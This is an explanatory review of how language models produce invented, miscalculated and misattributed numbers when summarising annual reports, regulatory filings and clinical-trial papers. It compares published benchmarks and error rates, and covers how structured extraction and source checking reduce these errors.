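# Invented and misattributed numbers in language-model summaries of long financial and scientific documents, and how repeated extraction and checking reduce them

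## What makes a number in a summary supported

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. People use these models to summarise or answer questions about documents they have no time to read in full, such as company annual reports and papers on medical trials. Most figures in the summaries are right, but some are unsupported by the document because the model made them up, calculated them wrongly, or copied them correctly but attached them to the wrong year, company or group of patients. The last kind of error is the hardest to notice, because anyone who looks for the figure in the document will find it.

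### How a model takes in a long document

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given a prompt (the user's request plus any document the user supplies), it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. It generates a revenue figure the same way it generates words, and no step compares the digits with the document unless someone builds a separate check.

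The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. In *LEDGER*, Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues (2026) collected 4,999 annual reports, averaging 138 pages and 126,274 tokens. In 2023, a report of that length would have nearly filled the 128,000-token window of OpenAI's GPT-4. The older GPT-3.5 had a window of only 16,000 tokens. When Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) tested it on one long section of company filings in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, on average less than a third of the text fit. Windows have since grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens, even for small models that run on a local machine, so an average report now fits.

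Retrieval takes less computation. A program splits the document into chunks, ranks them by how well they match the question, and passes only the top few to the model. If the chunk with the answer ranks too low, the model never receives it. Moslonka and colleagues tested three ranking methods on 10,000 questions, and the best placed on average 37% of a question's relevant pages in its top five. A figure like revenue appears on many pages, so the model may still receive it when one of those pages is missed. But *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI systems handle figures from US financial filings, found that six searches of five chunks each retrieved everything needed for only 57% of questions.

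### Why these documents are hard

The US Form 10-K is the annual report that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the sample of Cao and colleagues, the section in which management discusses the year's results averages about 17,000 words and 480 numbers, and some 62% of those numbers appear only in tables. To interpret a number in a table, a reader needs the year from the column heading, the unit, which is often given above the table, and any exclusion, which may be in a footnote. Martin (2026), in *Reclassified to Conform*, notes that a 10-K also includes earlier periods, with two balance sheets and three years of income and cash flows. Nearly every figure therefore appears near another of similar size with the same label.

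Sometimes the unit does not appear near the number. Investment managers list their holdings on Form 13F, which gave values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and has used dollars since. Zhu and colleagues use this as one of their traps, because a reader needs the filing date and the rule to know which unit applies.

Trial papers also pack many figures close together. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a reporting guideline by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), recommends reporting, for every outcome and treatment group, the number of patients analysed, the number with data at that time point and the result, followed by the estimated effect and its precision. In a trial with two groups, five outcomes and three time points, each outcome at each time point needs six group figures, one effect estimate and the two ends of a confidence interval, which expresses the estimate's precision.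 That makes 9 × 15 = 135 figures, not counting side effects or subgroups, and many of them differ only in a decimal.

### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source document, even where the document is wrong, and true if it agrees with the facts. Researchers often call failures of either kind "hallucinations". *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for such errors, distinguishes the two kinds by the reference used to judge the output.

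A number in a summary can be true but unsupported by the source, or supported but false. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, examined one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article covered the race for London mayor without mentioning the year, but a model's otherwise garbled summary correctly dated the election to 2016. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions when they were correct, but over 90% of what the systems of that time added from outside the article was wrong.

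*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into two tests. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. It fails the factual test only if the reference text contradicts a claim, or if a specific assertion, such as a date or a number, is false. A plain correct answer passes both tests, while a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail added fails both. A correct answer with a true detail that is missing from the reference text fails the faithfulness test but passes the factual test.

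The stricter test makes sense for figures in a summary of accounts or trial results, because a reader can check them only against the document. Under this test, a number is invented if it is neither printed in the source nor derivable from it, even if it happens to be true.

A faithful summary can repeat a mistake in its source. Martin found that Palantir, a software company, once attached three years of numbers to the wrong lines of its accounts. A summary that copied them exactly would have been faithful to the filing but wrong. Whether a figure is supported also depends on which filing is being summarised. Apple's report for fiscal 2021 lists "other" financing cash flow for 2020 as an outflow of $126 million. The next year's report lists the same line for the same year as an inflow of $754 million, because Apple had since included $880 million of stock proceeds in it. Both figures were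 correct when Apple filed them.

### A figure and its five bindings

A number claim is one figure in a model's output together with the description the output attaches to it. No one can check "48.6" alone. Five links, or bindings, make it a claim, and Zhu and colleagues record them for every figure they audit (they call the measure the "concept"). The same five apply to trial papers with slight adaptation.

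| Binding | In an annual report | In a trial paper |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | the company or subsidiary | the study and treatment group |
| Measure | revenue, operating income | the outcome and the statistic, such as mean change in blood pressure |
| Period | a fiscal year, a quarter-end | the time point, such as week 8 |
| Unit | thousands of dollars, shares | millimetres of mercury, per cent |
| Scope | all operations or a part of them | all patients or a subgroup |

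In company accounts, machine-readable tags called XBRL label each figure with its concept, entity, period and unit, and a checking program can use these labels. Trial papers need finer distinctions, especially within the measure. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, tells reviewers in its handbook to record five elements for each outcome. Four of them define the measure: what the trial measured, with which instrument, as which metric (a final score or a change from the start) and in which aggregate form (such as a mean or a proportion). The fifth is when the measurement was taken.

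*Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) lists confusing the standard deviation with the standard error among the most common mistakes human reviewers make. The standard deviation measures how widely patients differ, while the standard error measures the uncertainty in their average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. With 100 patients, a standard deviation of 12 gives a standard error of 1.2, so copying the wrong one produces a tenfold error. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) requires a model to keep each effect size together with its population, variables and statistical method, and names "numeric misattribution" as one of the ways models fail to do this.

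### One table, one sentence, six errors

Suppose an annual report by an imaginary company, Brandt Tools, contains this table.

*Brandt Tools, Inc.: income for years ended 31 December (thousands of dollars, except per-share amounts)*

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 48,620 | 45,110 |
| of which Kessel Pumps (subsidiary) | 12,504 | 11,902 |
| Operating costs | 41,310 | 38,900 |
| Operating income | 7,310 | 6,210 |
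| Earnings per share | 0.62 | 0.51 |

*Continuing operations only.*

A number in a summary is supported if a reader can find both its figure and its meaning in the source, or correctly compute them from it. A model summarises the table as "Brandt Tools' revenue from continuing operations rose 7.8% to $48.6 million in 2025." Both numbers in this sentence are supported. The first row of the table lists revenue of 48,620 thousand dollars, which rounds to $48.6 million. The growth rate is (48,620 − 45,110) / 45,110, or 7.78%, which rounds to 7.8%.

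The obvious check is to search the report for each figure, ignoring commas and allowing for correct rounding and a change from thousands to millions. This check gives the following results for six altered versions of the sentence.

| Altered wording | Error | Does the search catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| "to $51.9 million in 2025" | invented number | Yes: nothing matches |
| "rose 7.2%" | arithmetic: the rise divided by 2025 revenue | It raises a flag, but also for the correct 7.8% |
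| "to $48.7 million in 2025" | rounding | Yes |
| "to $45.1 million in 2025" | wrong period | No: 45,110 is the 2024 figure |
| "to $48,620 in 2025" | wrong unit | No: the digits match exactly |
| "Kessel Pumps' revenue … to $48.6 million" | wrong entity | No: the figure is the whole company's |

The arithmetic and rounding errors are miscalculated numbers, which the model derived incorrectly from real source values. In a real example from Cao and colleagues, a summary listed $600 million in term loans for a company whose filing listed one of $300 million and one of $250 million. The errors in period, unit and entity are misattributed numbers, which the model copied correctly but used to describe the wrong thing. The search would also miss a wrong measure ("operating income of $48.6 million") or a wrong scope ("revenue from all operations").

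A search of the source can match a wrong number. With a tolerance of 1%, it would accept $48.7 million, which is off by 0.16% because of a rounding error. The 0.05% tolerance that Moslonka and colleagues use to score extracted values would rule it out. In a long document, an invented figure can also match a number by chance. There are 2,700 possible values with three significant digits and three possible places for the decimal point. If the 480 numbers in a typical management discussion were spread evenly over those values, about one invented figure in six would find a match.

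Rejecting every figure that does not appear in the filing would cause false alarms, because many of those figures are legitimate calculations. In summaries by Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, almost a quarter of the figures did not appear in the filing, and Cao and colleagues traced 86% of those to rounding, differences and rates of change.

Misattributed numbers are a worse problem for the search, because they do appear in the document. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022. The model answered 256. The filing lists 256 shares for one firm in the group, but the group as a whole held 2,854,645. In another case, a model misread a column of dollar amounts as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as "$0.54 million".

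To catch such errors, a system has to store the bindings with the figure instead of leaving them to the wording of a sentence. In extraction, a model pulls specified values from a document into named fields (entity, measure, period, unit, scope and value). A sub-query is one narrow question split off from a broad request, such as "Brandt Tools, revenue, 2025" from "summarise the year". A provenance record is a stored pointer from a value to its exact source passage or table cell, and validation means checking the value against the source before using it in the answer.

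### Recall, precision and coverage

Now ask a system for all ten values in the Brandt table. Three ratios describe how it does:

- coverage = values answered / values requested
- precision = correct values / values answered
- recall = correct values / values requested

When the source contains every requested value, as here, recall equals precision times coverage.

Suppose the system fills in all ten fields and gets eight right. Coverage is 100%, and precision and recall are both 80%. If it is then told to leave a field blank when in doubt, it fills in only five fields, all correctly. Its error rate, counted over the answers it gives, falls from 20% to zero, but recall also falls, from 80% to 50%. The system has dropped two wrong values and three right ones without getting better at reading the table. That is a good trade for some users, but anyone who sees only the error rate will think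 the system reads the table better.

Real systems differ in how often they leave values out. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, had three models extract data from 58 trial papers and found high precision but poor recall, because the models omitted values that the papers contained. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each declined to answer for more than 17% of the requested values and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for 3.3%, which is one reason the researchers would not rank the three. Omissions are harder to detect in free summaries, because nobody has listed the values that should be in them. GPT-3.5 wrote summaries with no numbers, and therefore no wrong numbers, for 831 of the 1,000 filings that Cao and colleagues gave it.

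A blank can also be the correct answer. The Brandt table has no figure for 2023, so a request for 2023 revenue should return a blank. Zhu and colleagues likewise count a refusal as correct when the filing doesn't contain the requested information.

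## Number errors in answers drawn from financial filings

When researchers check the numbers that language models draw from company filings, the most common error is usually misattribution, in which a real figure is given the wrong label. Published error rates range from a few in ten thousand to nearly half, depending on the documents, the questions and what counts as an error.

### Hand-checked summaries from 2023

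Cao and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 10-K reports and asked the leading models of 2023 to summarise management's discussion of the year in each. A Cohere model answered 46.7% of the requests with an apology, and GPT-3.5 mostly left numbers out. The remaining models were Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4.

For each of these three models, the lead author checked every number in the summaries of 20 reports by hand. The author first collected each sentence in the report that contained the same value in any format. If none of them fitted the summary's wording, the author searched the rest of the report before calling the number wrong. (The team had tried to hand this job to GPT-4, which had trouble with it.)

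The errors fell into four types. "Fabricated" numbers are invented, and arithmetic and rounding errors are miscalculations. A "context mismatch" is a misattributed number, such as a $75 million profit that a summary presents as debt.

| Share of checked numbers | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Wrong rounding | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
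| Misattributed | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| Sum of the four types | 4.85% | 3.97% | 4.92% |
| Total stated in the paper | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |

Misattributed numbers are the most common type of error for all three models. The four types add up to the stated total only for Claude 2.1, and it is unclear what the other two models' unaccounted-for errors were.

The percentages are consistent with 16 wrong numbers out of 247 for Claude 2.0, 10 out of 252 for Claude 2.1 and 7 out of 122 for GPT-4. These samples are too small to rank the models. GPT-4's true rate, for example, could plausibly lie anywhere from 3% to 11%. One person also made all the judgements, and at least one judgement looks doubtful. The paper's example of a context mismatch is a summary that puts marketplace subscriptions at 89% of 2018 revenue. The filing gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017, so the summary seems to be right.

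Cao and colleagues also found that most figures in these reports appear only in tables, yet such figures made up 8.4% of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries and 5.0% in GPT-4's. The error rates above therefore mostly cover numbers from running text, and the models' accuracy on table figures is almost untested. A longer prompt, which told GPT-4 to work step by step and attend to the tables, raised its share of table-only figures to 19.5%. In a check of ten summaries, the prompt also reduced GPT-4's errors, but it did not help Claude 2.1.

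The models also favoured the opening pages. Roughly a third of the summary sentences were near-copies of a sentence in the report, so the researchers could trace their source. More than 60% of GPT-4's traced material came from the first fifth of the report. Because these discussions open with an overview, the researchers shuffled the paragraphs and generated new summaries to test whether the models were selecting material for its importance or its position. Claude drew evenly on all parts of the shuffled text but still used mostly paragraphs from the original opening, which suggests that it selected important material regardless of position. GPT-4 still favoured whatever came first.

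### How NumTrace separates a figure from its meaning

A single verdict of "wrong" does not show whether a model miscopied a figure or mislabelled it. Some checkers, such as FinGround and VeriFin, check a number's meaning as well as its value but give one label for both. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested three current models with NumTrace, which scores value and meaning separately.

Its 540 questions draw on 2,163 documents. Of these, 120 ask for debt, earnings per share and fourth-quarter figures from the financial statements of 30 large US companies. Another 200 ask about the deferred pay that the same companies owe their executives, which they disclose in a table in the annual proxy statement. The remaining 220 ask about the shares that 30 investment managers reported on Form 13F.

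Every model went through the same four steps:

1. Retrieve: the model writes up to six searches, and each returns the five chunks whose words match best.
2. Extract: it quotes each line that contains a number it needs.
3. Calculate: it picks a scale and a formula for each answer, and a program does the arithmetic.
4. Write: it produces a short report with a citation after each number.

The models had no other tools and no web access. A scoring program then ran three checks on each number. *Value* passes if the digits match the cited figure at the stated rounding or, for a calculated number, if the inputs match and the arithmetic is right. This check ignores scale, so "$0.54 million" passes when the cited figure is printed as $542. *Binding* passes if all five bindings are right. *Support* passes if the cited document is authoritative, no later version has replaced it, and it supports both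 the figure and its meaning.

| Share of scored numbers | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value passes | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Binding passes | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Support passes | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Value passes, binding fails | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| – in financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| – in deferred pay | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
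| – in 13F holdings | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |

The models rarely miscopied numbers. Of the numbers that failed at least one verdict, 67.5% for DeepSeek, 77% for GPT-6 Astra and 81.8% for Claude had the right value but the wrong binding. Zhu and colleagues call these "right number, wrong account" errors. Most are misattributed numbers, but some are correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The shares fall to 54%, 62% and 72% after excluding calculations whose only fault was a result that did not match the reference answer.

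### Group totals and other misattributed figures

The hardest questions were about the combined holding of a group of affiliated managers, which may be spread over several 13F reports. To add it up, a reader has to find each member's report and check a column that lists the other managers who share each position. A member's rows count only if the managers listed there can be traced to the group. For these questions, binding passed for 48.5% of Claude's numbers, 41.9% of GPT-6 Astra's and 43.0% of DeepSeek's. For questions about a single manager's position on the same form, it passed for 88% to 100%.

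In the Point72 answer from the previous section, GPT-6 Astra gave one firm's 256 shares as the total for a group of three firms. The answer passed on value because the model had copied the figure exactly. It failed on binding because the entity and scope were wrong, and on support because a row about one firm cannot support a claim about the group. The mistake first appeared in the extraction step, when the model matched the row to the question, and remained through the calculating and writing steps.

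That answer was too small by a factor of 11,000, which might make a reader suspicious. The same mistake was harder to notice when Claude gave Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the holding of the whole Prudential group, which had 28,526,203. Group questions make up 11% of the test but accounted for 44% of the errors in which a correct value had the wrong binding. In half of those cases, the model had reported one manager's own position.

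Across the whole test, 64% of such errors come from using the wrong measure, 13% from the wrong period, and 12% from the wrong entity or scope. When asked how much debt ExxonMobil had due within a year at the end of 2024, both Claude and GPT-6 Astra answered $4.89 billion. The table row they used covers only long-term debt due within a year, and adding $63 million of bank loans brings the total to $4.955 billion. DeepSeek gave Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026 as $7.832 billion, a figure from a first-quarter report. The correct figure was $9.227 billion.

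A number can be correct even when a model takes it from the wrong source. One model was asked about Apple's limit on deferred pay in fiscal 2022 and took the 50% figure from the proxy statement for fiscal 2024. The limit was the same in both years, so checking the answer against the answer key would not have caught the error. Zhu and colleagues found 37 such numbers, most of them from the wrong year.

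### How reliable the NumTrace rates are

Some errors on 13F questions occur because the model never received the text it needed to answer. The standard searches found everything needed for only 10% of the questions about a manager's three largest positions, compared with 57% overall.

The pass rates also exclude anything a model declined to answer, and Claude and GPT-6 Astra declined about five times as often as DeepSeek. The scoring program could not score 36.8% of the numbers Claude wrote, compared with 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 20.8% for DeepSeek, mostly because the reference data had no figure for the cited source. If the skipped or unscored numbers were harder than the rest, the pass rates overstate the models' accuracy.

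The group results come from only nine usable groups. When Zhu and colleagues resampled the groups to estimate how much chance could affect the results, Claude's 48.5% had a range of 29% to 68%. The exact figure is therefore imprecise, though all three models did badly.

The most serious limitation is the scorer. Its first version passed only 70.8% of Claude's bindings. The researchers examined a sample of 224 failures and found that 172 were the scorer's mistakes, such as failing to parse a time period written in words. Fixing the scorer raised Claude's pass rate to 93.8% with no change to Claude's answers. That 23-point increase is more than twice the largest gap between the models.

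After freezing the repaired scorer, the researchers had a financial analyst check 360 of the numbers against the filings. About 20% of the numbers that the scorer had marked as binding failures were correct, and about 5% of those it had passed were wrong. Weighted to cover all scored numbers, the analyst's binding rate was 88.0%, close to the scorer's 90.6% on the same sample. But the analyst's rates put Claude ahead of GPT-6 Astra, 94.4% to 89.7%, while the full automatic results put GPT-6 Astra ahead. Of 14 sampled answers on group totals that the scorer had passed, the analyst judged 11 wrong.

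### When the right page is already in front of the model

Better searches would not remove all of these errors. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) gave ten small open models only three pages per question, drawn from 90 recent filings. For 875 of the 1,000 questions, one of the pages contained the answer. The models had to name the page and quote the passage with the number, and a program rejected any answer whose quote was not on that page or did not contain the number.

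The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the 875 questions correctly. Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers passed every check. Of these, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the right line but the wrong column or period, and 13% were for the wrong item. In one case, Qwen was asked about a cash-flow item at Bank of America for the nine months to September 2025. It quoted the correct line, which contains four figures, but reported −2,874 instead of 3,145.

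Most errors here involve units, whereas most in NumTrace come from choosing the wrong measure. One likely reason is that Nandula names the line item in the question, which makes the right line easier to find. In NumTrace, the model has to work out which item an ordinary question refers to.

The ten models averaged 41.4% on numbers in prose, compared with 79.2% on current figures in the main statements, which are tables. They scored 46.0% on business segments, where one label can apply to several parts of a company.

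For the other 125 questions, none of the three pages contained the answer, so the correct response was "not found". The ten models still gave 73 figures that passed every check. Nandula calls these answers invented, but they are misattributed numbers in the sense used here, because each figure appears in a genuine quote.

Questions that span several filings are even harder. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about one passage, several companies, or one company over several years. The models were given the relevant passages, and three of them, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, graded all the answers. GPT-5 with web search was fully correct on 43% to 44% of each kind of question, while human experts scored 92%, 83% and 86% respectively. Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, had the highest score on single passages, 57.5%, but scored only 3.3%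 on company comparisons.

Some of the wrong answers misattribute numbers. One model gave two correct revenue shares, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years. Another attributed a company's improved cash position to its rival. But the low scores overstate how often the numbers are wrong, because incomplete answers also count as incorrect. On single passages, 41% of GPT-5's answers were incomplete but free of factual errors, and 15% contained an error or contradiction. That second share rose to 29% on comparisons.

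When given passages from a search program instead, no model that Jiang and colleagues tested answered more than 26.2% of any kind of question correctly. For 57.6% of the comparison questions, the search did not find material on every company involved.

### Reports by research agents and human analysts

A research agent is a language model that searches for sources over many steps and writes a full report. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial agents from 2025 for reports on 25 large US companies, in the style of two firms of human analysts. They used language models to split each report into claims and compare every claim with the page it cited.

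For reports in the first firm's style, the cited pages supported 84.9% of the numeric claims by OpenAI's agent, 73.7% by Perplexity's, 68.8% by Google's Gemini and 50.2% by xAI's Grok. Some of the other claims are still true. For example, one report said Amazon had 10.6 billion shares and cited a web page that does not mention the figure, but other evidence supports it.

Haque and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 check the human analysts' reports. It classed 4.72% of the claims in the first firm's reports and 2.32% in the second firm's as errors. The researchers examined some of these errors and found that most came from rounding or from sources that disagreed. For example, one analyst put Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Momenta Pharmaceuticals at $6 billion, while a filing implied $6.5 billion. The second firm's figures need particular caution because the published shares of confirmed, unverifiable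 and wrong claims add up to only 56%.

The analysts' 4.72% error rate is not directly comparable to the 11.2% of claims by OpenAI's agent that the study labels hallucinated. Analysts often cite no sources, so GPT-5.2 checked their claims by searching the web and counted an error when it found conflicting evidence. An agent's claim counted as hallucinated whenever the page it cited did not contain the claim.

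A low error rate per claim can still leave many documents with an error. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) checked 77,272 claims in 1,440 memos, an average of 54 per memo. The evidence contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If errors were spread randomly across claims, 47% to 62% of the memos would have had at least one, so the errors probably cluster in some memos, though this is little help to a reader who doesn't know which ones.

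Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, found an even wider gap. They gave 230 real financial requests to 18 agents, each a language model combined with a program that supplies its tools. Depending on the agent, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47.0% of responses contained at least one such claim. The average share of affected responses rose from 12.2% for simple lookups to 19.6% for the most complex requests. One agent wrote that shares in the toy maker Pop Mart were up 16.6% for the year, although the prices it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

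These rates count a claim as hallucinated only if nothing in the agent's record of searches and calculations supports it and outside evidence contradicts it. They exclude wrong figures that the agent repeats from a data service. They also exclude true claims that the record does not support, although such claims would fail a test of faithfulness. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest share of responses containing hallucinations, 0.9%, but 14.78% of its claims were true and unsupported by the record.

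### Why the rates cannot be lined up

| Test | What the rate counts | What makes it an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | numbers in summaries | the filing does not support the number | 4.0–6.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | scored numbers | value, binding or support fails | 6.8–22.0% |
| Nandula | answers | a wrong value passes every check | 3.6–15.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | whole answers by GPT-5, given the right passages | a factual error or contradiction | 15–29% |
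| Haque and colleagues | claims in agents' reports | the cited page does not contain the claim | 10.8–45.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | claims in memos | the evidence contradicts the claim | 1.2–1.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | claims in responses | the agent's record lacks support and outside evidence contradicts the claim | 0.03–2.4% |

GPT-6 Astra appears in two of these tests, which otherwise differ in almost every respect. In NumTrace, 6.8% of its scored numbers failed a verdict. In *AgenticFinBench*, fewer than 1% of its whole responses contained a hallucinated claim. For NumTrace, Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose managers whose filings contain traps, such as amended reports and shared holdings, and allowed only keyword searches of a fixed collection. For *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou and colleagues took requests, most of them in Chinese, from real users and gave the model a wider set of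 tools.

Changing the unit of counting can change an error rate many times over. If one of the 50 numbers in a report is wrong, the error rate is 2% per number and 100% per report. The rate also changes if the count includes claims without numbers, as it does for research reports and agents' responses, or excludes questions the model declined to answer.

Some tests produce no error rate. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, had four language models grade banking documents from 0 to 5 on seven qualities, including numerical consistency and usefulness for decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.31 and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.09. These scores cannot be converted into a share of wrong numbers, because a document can lose points for a skipped step or a missing source even when every figure is right.

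## Number errors in data taken from scientific papers

When language models extract figures from scientific papers, they leave out far more than they get wrong. Many of the wrong ones are real figures that belong to another patient group, time point or analysis. People who extract figures by hand also make many errors, so the answer keys that researchers use to score the models contain mistakes.

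### What a meta-analysis takes from each paper

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. If the outcome is an event, such as death, reviewers need the number of events and the number of patients in each group, or four figures for a two-group trial. If the outcome is a measurement, such as blood pressure, they need the mean, the standard deviation and the number of patients in each group, or six figures. Some reviews instead use an effect size reported in the paper, such as a correlation.

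These figures are only useful together if they describe the same result. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for automated meta-analysis that identifies each result by its study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis. SELECT2, a trial of surgery to remove blood clots in large strokes, shows why such details matter. In the treatment group, 42 of 178 patients died in hospital, and 68 of 177 had died by day 90. Both counts are correct, but a review of deaths at 90 days can only use the second.

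### How one wrong count shifts a pooled result

The risk ratio is the share of treated patients who have the event, divided by the share in the control group. If the event is harmful, a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. To pool several trials, a common method gives each one this weight:

weight = 1 / (1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂)

Here a and c are the numbers of events in the treatment and control groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Trials with more events usually get more weight. The pooled ratio is the weighted average of the trials' ratios, calculated on a logarithmic scale.

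Suppose a review covers two trials of a drug to prevent heart attacks. In trial A, 30 of the 200 treated patients had a heart attack, and 18 of those 30 were over 65. A model copies the 18 from the row for older patients instead of the 30, but gets the other three figures right.

| | Treatment | Control | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A, correct | 30 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.75 | 20.7 |
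| Trial A, wrong count | 18 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.45 | 14.2 |
| Trial B | 45 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 0.90 | 29.2 |
| Pooled, correct | | | 0.83 (0.63 to 1.10) | |
| Pooled, wrong count | | | 0.72 (0.53 to 0.97) | |

The correct count gives an interval that includes 1, so the trials leave open whether the drug works, but the wrong count moves the whole interval below 1 and makes the drug appear to prevent heart attacks.

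### Asking for more fields at once

Tan and D'Souza tested how well models keep related figures together. They collected 52 papers on five topics: hotel energy use (civil engineering), body measurements and eye health (medicine), plant stress (agriculture), carbon storage and biodiversity (environmental science), and compassion and burnout (social science). One expert extracted the correct answers by hand, including 1,147 effect sizes.

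GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, then answered the same queries without tools. The simplest queries were for one property, such as the country or the sample size. Others covered several properties that belong together. The longest were for a full association record, which consists of a predictor, an outcome, the statistical method, the effect size and any attached conditions. A record counted as correct only if every field matched and the model named the right paper.

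The models either read one paper at a time and combined the answers afterwards, or received all the papers on a topic in one prompt. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1 and are low if either is low.

| Query | Qwen3-VL, one paper | GPT-5.2, one paper | Qwen3-VL, all papers | GPT-5.2, all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property of the study | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
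| Several properties of the study | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| One property of the analysis | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Several properties of the analysis | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Full association record | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All queries, including calculations | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

For single properties, the models averaged 0.72 on the country and 0.70 on the sample size, but only 0.35 on the study population, which papers describe in many different ways. Scores for the analyses fell with each added field, from 0.26 for pairs of a predictor and an outcome to 0.21 with the statistical method, and to zero with the effect size and conditions as well.

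Qwen3-VL's overall score was almost twice as high when it read one paper at a time. GPT-5.2 also did slightly better overall with single papers, but it found individual properties of the study more reliably when it had all the papers at once, and its overall score in agriculture was also higher with all the papers.

### How the records come apart

One common error was role reversal, in which the model swapped the predictor and the outcome. For example, it would record a study that used compassion to predict burnout as one that used burnout to predict compassion. Of 4,430 wrong records in the queries about variable pairs, 688 (15.5%) were exact swaps. Table headings often made the roles clear, but the models tended to follow the order in which the text mentioned the variables.

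In other records, the variables were right but the rest came from a different analysis in the same paper. Tan and D'Souza call this "binding drift" and found it in 518 of 2,403 wrong records (21.6%). It was most common in papers that reuse the same variables in several tables. Tan and D'Souza do not count misattributed numbers separately. Their closest count is the one for binding drift, which also includes records in which only the method or the condition is wrong.

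A third problem was compression, in which models returned only some of the results from papers that had many. Average recall for full records was 0.45 in papers with one to five results and 0.32 in papers with 31 or more. For several of the densest papers, the models got no records right.

Small extraction errors also made calculations wrong. The models correctly counted the studies with more than 100 participants in only 20% of cases, even though the extraction used for the count scored 0.66. One missing or wrong sample size can change the count.

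The score of zero for full records is hard to reconcile with a recall of 0.32 to 0.45 on the same task. Both could be true only if fewer than one in 400 of the returned records were correct, and the models returned far too few records for that. The recall figures probably come from looser matching, so it is safer to read the zero as a failure to get every field right under strict scoring than as a failure to find anything.

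Tan and D'Souza report an input length of about 20,000 tokens per topic, or roughly 2,000 per paper, which is far too short for full articles. Unless this is a misprint, much of the text may never have reached the models.

### Missing values outnumber wrong ones

The benchmark by Li and colleagues, published in *Research Synthesis Methods* in January 2026, measures omissions more directly. The tests took place in April 2025, so they used older models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini. The 58 trial papers came from six meta-analyses, two each on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics. Li and colleagues measured how much three other strategies improved on a generic prompt.

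| Strategy | What happens | Recall (points) | Precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | the model rereads the paper and corrects its first answer | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Merging | Gemini combines the three models' answers, by majority where possible | +5.9 | +2.0 |
| Tailored prompt | the prompt names the outcomes that the meta-analysis needs | +14.8 | −0.8 |

Recall was lowest for statistical results, ranging from 0.21 to 0.76 depending on the model and strategy. For basic study information, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. Precision varied much less, and with tailored prompts, 81% to 92% of the statistical values that the models returned were correct.

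The gain from tailored prompts suggests that models could read some of the values they omitted. The answer key contained only the outcomes that each meta-analysis had used, and the generic prompt did not name them, so a model could lose points for omitting a value it had not been specifically asked for.

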